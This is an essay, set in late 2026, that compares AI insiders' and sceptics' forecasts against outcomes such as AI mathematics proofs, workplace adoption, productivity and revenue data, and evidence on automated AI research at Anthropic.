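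The table below includes both of these and predictions from each side that turned out well. Some of the forecasts had already been graded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for future events. Epoch AI grades a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group counts as insiders here. Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's forecast, and The Decoder judged a forecast by the mathematician Terence Tao.

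The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) set no date, but newspapers reported it as a judgement on what AI could do. This section omits Ursula von der Leyen's statement that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 because nobody can say what would count as approaching it.

| Side | Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Source |
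|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | It did so in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Outsider | Terence Tao, 2023 | AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematics | 2026 | Accurate | The Decoder |
| Outsider | Trent Kannegieter, August 2024 | AGI by 2027 is too early, because models can't reason and make things up | 2027 | Still open, but several of the weaknesses have gone | Kannegieter |
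| Outsider | Leiden Declaration, June 2026 | Governments shouldn't believe the hype about AI | None | AI proofs of famous conjectures within six months | *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* |
| Insider | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | A year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | 2026 | Held up well | Williams |
| Insider | Survey for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test | End of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
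| Insider | Survey for 2025 | Three AI companies earn $16 billion a year | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Insider | Survey for 2025 | 2% of Americans call technology the country's main problem | End of 2025 | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| Insider | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed. Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code for September 2026 | Fortune |
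| Insider | Eric Schmidt, reporting the industry's view, April 2025 | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers | April 2026 | Missed | His Washington talk |
| Insider | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for AGI | 2027 | Still open | The scenario's authors |

### The Olympiad and other tests

The subject experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI did reach that level by 2025, so both groups were badly wrong, though the experts had thought it almost four times as likely.

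The forecasters underestimated AI progress on more than the Olympiad. The tournament also asked about scores on three tests, which covered mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. Across the Olympiad and these tests, superforecasters had given the four outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts had given them 24.6 percent.

Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters' caution usually serves them well. In the same tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules produce very different forecasts for AI, and the superforecasters seem to have stayed too close to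 the no-change rule.

### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI progress continued to surprise well-informed mathematicians in 2026. In January, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who follows AI closely, rated the models of the time at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single new result was a world-beating breakthrough. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

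The Leiden Declaration came out 13 days later. A working group had spent eight months on it after a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype," the declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and advises them to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases.

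The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) presented this as a warning about AI's mathematical abilities, a claim that is much easier to test. The declaration does not predict that AI will fail, and it tells mathematical societies to prepare for major results "claimed using unconventional means". An official who remembered only the headline would have been badly prepared for what happened that autumn.

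In September OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. A dispute over credit followed, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than the standard method does. One such problem is splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts.

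The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes the messages she sent him that night. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" and that the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Three other computer scientists had heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish their own milestone result first, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

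OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and published results for 372 of them, roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research at this level. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find a case that breaks a rule. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

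On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

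In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. He was describing the models available then, so the later proof doesn't refute him, but the limit lasted only four months. Lean addresses the problem he identified because it rejects steps that only sound right. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had also published four questions to ask of any such proof, including whether the code proves the intended statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

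An official who had followed the Leiden Declaration's advice to ask mathematicians would therefore have had the right answer by 21 November. The declaration's more lasting criticism is that companies misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure their products' general reasoning ability. The proofs don't refute this criticism, because mathematics is unusual in that every step can be checked automatically.

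They do settle how good AI is at mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the best systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems and reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of them within a few months. There has been almost no practical effect so far. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he thinks people who keep stressing this misunderstand how mathematics eventually helps science and technology.

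### What happened to Kannegieter's list

Much of what Trent Kannegieter wrote in August 2024 was accurate about that summer's models. GPT-4 never got more than 10 percent of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. On the ARC puzzles, the best AI score was 43 percent, while people averaged 84 percent. He concluded that models match patterns without learning the rules behind them, and that fixing this would take new tools and more time.

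The new tools arrived quickly. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on ARC using an enormous amount of computing, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems in steps. Kannegieter had doubted that working in steps would help much, because a model would still have to choose the right steps and carry out each one correctly.

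His argument about made-up information has held up better. He warned that an AI researcher that invented things even occasionally, and then built on them, would soon be useless. Lean removes this danger in mathematics, but lawyers and hospitals have no equivalent. Narayanan's team also found that the reliability of AI agents improved much more slowly than their accuracy. Kannegieter's one dated claim, that 2027 is too early for AGI, cannot be confirmed for more than a year.

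### Insiders on code, money and the public

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

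Anthropic may have passed 90 percent some months earlier, but that figure covers only the firm that makes Claude, while Fortune reported a forecast about all code. A bank with forty-year-old software and strict rules about who may change it would be well behind. Amodei was probably too optimistic about the models as well as the speed of adoption, since Andrej Karpathy still found agents no net help with unusual code in October 2025. But Amodei was right that programmers would still have to tell the AI what to build.

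Amodei later told Patel that the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two", although he hadn't foreseen the specific direction programming took. That margin is reasonable for a technology that might have taken fifty years, but it is large for a six-month forecast and covers much of the gap between people who expect AGI in 2027 and those who expect it in 2030.

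Schmidt's claim fared worse than Amodei's because it required employers to replace their programmers. A company can have AI write nearly all of its code and still keep its programmers to direct and review the work, as Anthropic does.

Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted AI capabilities well. Of their median forecasts for five tests, two were nearly exact and two were fairly close. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, they forecast 62 percent and the best model scored 82 percent. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

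The forecasters were much less accurate about the world outside the companies. They overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Contrary to what a critic would expect, they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by nearly half, even though they were more bullish about AI than almost anyone. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. This doesn't show that AI was raising output faster than expected, because a firm can pay for a tool and gain little from it.

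Epoch AI also compared the forecasters who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. A person can therefore predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about AGI, because much of the disagreement is over what the scores mean.

### Scenarios and moving dates

Daniel Kokotajlo published his story about the years up to 2026 in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Williams, though a sceptic, counts it in the believers' favour and thinks they have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics. But a story is harder to score than a probability, because a reader has to decide which details matter. Kokotajlo's story is also famous partly because it was accurate. Other people have written AI scenarios that nobody checks, and if enough people write them, one will do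 well by luck.

*AI 2027* has AI take over programming in 2027. By the start of 2026, its co-author Kokotajlo had moved his median date for that to late 2029. But in November he and his colleagues were back to earlier dates, and expected automated research, an even harder milestone, in 2027.

This group's central estimate moved by about two years within a year. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and the group publishes its reasons. But a government that had planned around the January date would have had to redo its plans by December, and the date could move back just as fast.

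### Who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the most discussed reversal. He used to say that models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

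Progress in mathematics was a major reason. His first prediction follows fairly naturally from that progress, since AI research also has measurable results, although experiments take longer to run than proofs take to check. His second prediction requires similar progress in fields where attempts can't be scored automatically, and the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence for that.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November Nextgov/FCW article headlined *'I was seriously wrong'*. Litt changed his mind too. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he wrote that AI systems were resolving major open questions by themselves. He found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but expected that it would. Tao also began as a sceptic, but changed his mind earlier than most. He forecast this progress in 2023,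 as an academic with no AI company to promote.

Very few people changed their views in the other direction in 2026. LeCun did not change his. Tadepalli became less comfortable with a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 after studying METR's assessment of Anthropic, but he had not previously been a critic of short timelines.

Much of this apparently one-sided shift rests on the same evidence. Patel and Litt were both responding to results in mathematics, and many of the others who revised their dates in November had just read METR's assessment. If the mathematics results and METR's assessment turn out to be poor guides to what AI can do in office work or medicine, everyone who relied on them will have been wrong for the same reason.

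### How much the record can show

There is strong evidence that outsiders underestimated what AI would be able to do. They wrote down probabilities in advance, and across several different tests they erred on the low side nearly every time. The experts and the survey's bullish forecasters also guessed too low more often than not, but by less.

There is less evidence that insiders overestimate AI's effects. Schmidt's claim about programmers and the survey's forecast of public concern are consistent with this, but the revenue forecast contradicts it. Amodei's forecast combined capability and adoption, so it can't be cleanly classed as a forecast of capability or of effects. The insiders' boldest economic forecasts, such as growth of 10 percent a year or more, mostly concern the late 2020s and the 2030s, so it is too early to judge them.

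The two kinds of prediction also carry different risks. Suppose an insider gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in a particular year, and an outsider gives it 2 percent. If the year passes without AGI, the outsider's forecast looks slightly better, because it gave that outcome a 98 percent chance and the insider's gave it 80 percent. If AGI arrives, the insider's forecast looks much better, because it gave that outcome ten times the probability. Sceptics who are right about AGI will therefore gain a little credit each year, while a single event like the Olympiad result can badly damage their record. The critics' record in 2026 would look worse than the insiders' even if AGI were thirty years away, provided that AI kept passing tests in the meantime.

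Accuracy on near-term questions is also a poor guide to who is right about the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate people were on the first 38 questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the subject experts gave it 9 percent.

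## How fast AI is spreading through work and the economy

As of late 2026, most surveys and official statistics support the critics' claim that even very capable AI will take years to change the economy. Workers have taken up AI about as fast as they took up personal computers, but firms have been slower to reorganise around it, and no national figure yet shows a clear gain in output. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even most optimists predicted.

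A firm can use AI for a long time before it gains much. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot about a tax rule in January and is using one every morning by June. In the autumn, her employer lets an AI agent sort the invoices and moves two clerks to chasing late payments. The following year, the firm serves more clients with the same staff. A survey could count the firm as an AI user from January, a year before its output grew.

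### How many people and firms use AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Their follow-up, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), put the figure at 54.6 percent.

In the 2024 survey, 27 percent of workers had used AI for their jobs in the previous week, but only 10 percent used it every workday. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts use at work at about 41 percent by November 2025, and TechInformed reports 43 percent for January 2026. The rise since 2024 is probably smaller than it looks, because the 27 percent counts only people who had used AI that week.

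Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how fast generative AI and older technologies spread, counting from the year of each one's first mass-market product. By this measure, generative AI spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer, and through the population faster than either the computer or the internet. But a firm in the 1980s had to buy a computer for every desk, while a chatbot is free to try and runs on devices people already own. Given that advantage, generative AI's spread through workplaces has not been especially fast.

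Computers are also the classic example of a technology whose productivity gains came late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) think AI may be following the same pattern.

Surveys of firms give much lower figures than surveys of workers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). This figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting firms by their number of employees raised the share from 18 percent to 32 percent. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from people who use chatbots on their own initiative, as Scott Alexander does when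 he checks treatment plans.

Official figures can also make AI use look widespread or rare depending on how a survey words its question and whom it asks. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series would show a jump that partly reflects the new question. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms find the opposite, according to *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In Texas, two thirds of firms in a May 2026 survey said they used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier, according to *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026).

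Firms' plans don't suggest a sudden change. In the Census survey, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, only slightly more than were using it already. Firms have predicted their AI use fairly well before. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly that many did.

AI has spread to many kinds of work, but adoption mostly stays below half of workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40 percent of job tasks, at least one in five workers use generative AI. People who do similar work differ a lot in how much they use it.

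Korinek and colleagues published scenarios for 2030 in which AI does 4 percent of all work (modest) or 12 percent (substantial). As a rough comparison, one in five workers using AI on 40 percent of tasks would amount to 8 percent of all work, so the United States may already be past the modest scenario four years early. But the survey probably counts people who use AI for a task only occasionally as users, which would make the true share lower.

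### Changed work and unchanged pay in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on what happens after people adopt AI comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours.

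Employers greatly affected how much workers used AI. Where the employer did nothing, about 40 percent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where the employer encouraged AI use, paid for a company chatbot and trained the staff, 93 percent had tried one. Even then, only 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day.

About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active employers had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. At other workplaces, 8 percent of users had.

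Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after chatbots arrived. The estimated effects on pay and hours were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This held even for daily users who reported large benefits. Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, and the small group who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did.

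An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The new title gives more weight to the reorganisation of work, but the finding on pay is the same.

Critics of short timelines can cite this as strong evidence of a lag, but the records end in December 2024, before agents could do a day's programming. The study also didn't measure output, because Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022. A salaried accountant who saves an hour a day and spends it on another client produces more without any change in pay or hours. Most chatbot users who saved time said they put it into other work, so output at these firms could have risen without showing up in the study's data.

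### Jobs for beginners and call-centre staff

If AI is replacing workers, young people in office jobs should be among the first to lose work, since they do many of the routine tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of early-career Americans had fallen sharply since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but they also had data on which firms had adopted chatbots, and young people's employment had fallen no more at those firms than at others. Something besides AI must therefore explain the early decline in Denmark, and it may explain some of the American decline.

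By 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would have produced, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The shortfall equals about 4.5 percent of such jobs. The researchers found that firms were hiring less rather than laying people off, and cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be responsible. White-collar employment started falling in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm could have replaced staff with it. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent decline.

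Most firms surveyed in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all in the next year.

Call centres are a better test, because chatbots were built to answer routine questions. Global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings since 2009. In middle-income countries, other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs doesn't explain the decline there.

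In those countries, only 10.8 percent of call centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The call-centre employment figures can support either side. The decline closely followed the arrival of chatbots, and it is getting faster. But employment has fallen by only about 5 percent in nearly three years, although the head of TaskUs, which runs call centres, says AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. AI may also create some of this work in poorer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI makes labour easier to trade across borders by reducing language barriers. A company in Ohio might then move jobs to Manila that it would otherwise have kept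 in the United States.

### What the national figures can't separate

Output per hour in American businesses, excluding farms, rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which revised the figure up from 2.1 percent. That is close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. It is well above the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019, but productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, and about half of that period was before ChatGPT came out. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

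Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the latest quarter, the fastest since 2020, and rose 5 percent over the year at nonfinancial corporations. Optimists could cite both figures, but the corporate one partly reflects demand for AI rather than what its users gain, because it includes companies that sell chips and cloud computing to the AI industry. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

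Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, and American firms are buying a lot of it. Total factor productivity adjusts for this, but the quarterly releases don't include that measure.

There is some evidence that AI is raising productivity. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI was the cause. Industries such as software and finance might have become more productive anyway and also been quicker to try AI.

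The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, or 1.1 percent in three months, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) gave a similar rate, 4.4 percent, for the same quarter a year earlier. Growth dropped to 0.2 percent in the following quarter.

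GDP counts the building of AI as well as its use. If a company pays American workers to build a data centre, their work adds to GDP that year even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for the building. Buying imported chips does not itself add to GDP, because statisticians count the chips as investment but subtract the same amount as imports. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter, while a surge in chip imports held down GDP growth.

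Part of the 4.3 percent estimate for US third-quarter growth comes from a change in measurement. The first estimate was 3.4 percent, and much of the later upward revision to investment came from new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). If software was cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending bought more of it, so measured real output goes up. The new productivity figures use the revised output data, so they also reflect the change.

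In the third quarter of 2026, US employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The decline began long before generative AI, although an economy in which machines were replacing people might also look like this. By a different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of output was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). It was 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.7 percent in the third.

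The share fell one percentage point in two quarters, much faster than the earlier average of about 0.4 points a year. This could be an early effect of AI, but the share also falls when profits rise for other reasons, such as higher fuel prices.

### Revenue and programming

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a November securities filing. That $17 billion is more than the combined annualized revenue that Epoch AI's bullish forecasters had expected three companies to reach by the end of 2025.

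AI companies' revenue doesn't measure how much their customers gain. A firm that gained nothing from AI would eventually stop paying for it, but some customers may be paying for experiments they will later abandon, and others may save far more than they spend.

Anthropic's worldwide sales of $68 billion a year equal about 0.2 percent of American GDP. Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66 percent gain over a decade is worth about $200 billion a year. Anthropic's customers would already be gaining that much in total if they saved a net three dollars for every dollar they spent. Many of them are outside the United States and nobody has measured their savings, but the comparison shows how quickly an estimate like Acemoglu's could look too low.

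Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. If revenue kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, it would reach about $79 billion in the third quarter of 2027, or around 1 percent of American GDP at an annual rate. Customers would find it hard to keep spending that much if they weren't getting much in return.

Programming is the clearest case of people reorganising their work around AI. Anthropic's engineers now increasingly direct and review AI's work, and each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae. METR estimates that the company's AI progress had only about doubled in speed. So even where adoption has gone furthest, measuring AI's output can greatly overstate the organisation's gains.

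### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists have taken up AI faster than most occupations. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the saved time goes back into research.

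Seven hours is 17.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If a scientist's own time were the only limit, that would allow about 21 percent more research (1/(1 − 0.175) ≈ 1.21). But about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

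Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to think of ten promising experiments a month and had the equipment to run all ten. With AI they think of 14 but can still run only ten, so after a year they have 48 untested ideas and have run no more experiments than they would have without AI. They may still gain something by choosing the best ten each month, if they or the AI can tell which those are.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of people who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Some of AI's predictions can only be checked by experiment. Hall notes that to test a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein in a laboratory and try it in a living system.

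The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and most of the researchers who ran it work for Google, which sells AI. Both factors would probably make AI look more useful, so they don't explain why scientists reported bottlenecks. OpenAI's research also suggests that scientists use AI mostly away from the laboratory bench. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

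### What would show that the lag is ending

In 2025, a critic of short timelines would have been most surprised by Anthropic's revenue, and perhaps by how completely programming changed. Productivity growth of 2.4 percent would have seemed normal.

An insider would have been surprised by how few firms were using AI and how little unemployment it had caused. In 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Crosby described unemployment as relatively low in September 2026. More than one year has passed since Amodei's prediction, but he could still be right because the five years run until 2030.

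The readings in the last column below would be much stronger evidence that the lag is ending than better benchmark scores or more people trying chatbots, which would be weak evidence. The thresholds are rough, but if several were met at once, that would be hard to explain without AI.

| Measure | Latest reading | A sign that the lag is ending |
|---|---|---|
| American productivity growth | 2.4% in a year | Above 4% for two years, including in industries that don't supply data centres |
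| Pay and hours of Danish chatbot users | Less than 2% different from non-users' | A clear difference, in data that covers agents |
| Jobs for young Danes in exposed occupations | Falling equally at firms with and without chatbots | Falling faster at firms that use AI |
| Global call-centre employment | 5.3% below its 2023 peak | Falling by 10% or more a year |
| Scientists' untested hypotheses | Backlog growing for 41% | Backlogs shrinking while laboratories finish more experiments |

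Some of this evidence would arrive late. Humlum and Vestergaard's newest data were 15 months old when their paper came out in March 2026. If firms began to replace staff with agents in December 2026, a study with the same delay would not show it until March 2028.

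## Whether automated AI research could outrun slow adoption

Scott Alexander and colleagues argued that slow adoption outside AI companies would do little to slow AI research, because those companies already use their own latest models. If each model helped the company build the next one sooner, research could keep speeding up while the statistics on firms and jobs barely changed.

By late 2026, people with short timelines and their best-informed critics disagreed mainly about whether automated AI research could outrun slow adoption. The AI Futures Project expects automated research in 2027, and Narayanan treats recursive self-improvement as an event that could overturn his framework. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that it hasn't reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

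### How the loop works

A company can improve its models by training them with more computing power or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI agents that do research speed up the search for such methods. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double a company's overall progress.

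Suppose computing power and better methods have each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods would have to contribute three. Cotra gives a range of roughly two to three times for the required increase, because nobody knows exactly how much computing power and methods each contribute, or how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

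Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the two are equally important:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power would therefore take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Cotra raises the second figure to about ten, because the easiest discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. This would be equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but people can misjudge their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

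### What could slow it down

In Cotra's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but a weak-link model limits how much extra labour can help. With σ at one half and two equally important inputs, infinitely fast researchers with a fixed supply of chips could only double the rate of discovery. If methods are now improving two to three times as fast as before, companies are already at or above that ceiling, unless they have also been giving researchers chips at a faster rate. This is some evidence that computing power isn't yet a hard limit, but it could become one.

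Experiments also take time. Suppose a project takes six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for a model to train. If AI made the human work ten times as fast, the project would still take 4.6 weeks instead of ten, so the researchers would finish only about twice as many projects. They could run several experiments at once, but not when each depends on the result of the last.

Thomas Kwa's July 2026 analysis for METR shows how such limits can hide a large improvement. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa calculated that writing code might have become at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending the saved time on other work that was holding them up.

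Choosing the right experiments matters more when researchers have more ideas than they have chips to test them. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. That is fast progress, but choosing the next step in a project someone else designed is easier than deciding which project is worth months of work.

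It is also unclear how much of AI research a computer can check. One reader objected to Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, arguing that somebody has to define a measure of progress before an AI can improve on it, and that most of the difficulty is in finding a measure the AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods invented for a narrow purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it now underlies chatbots and image generators.

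Patel also paid for a study of why the early stage of training, in which models learn from large collections of text, has improved since 2019. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Automated researchers could presumably do this too, so the finding doesn't necessarily support the critics, even though an AI company can't produce all the world's data itself. The study used public datasets, though, and provides less evidence about the later stages of training, where a company may still need human experts, such as lawyers to teach a model to run a law firm.

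### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

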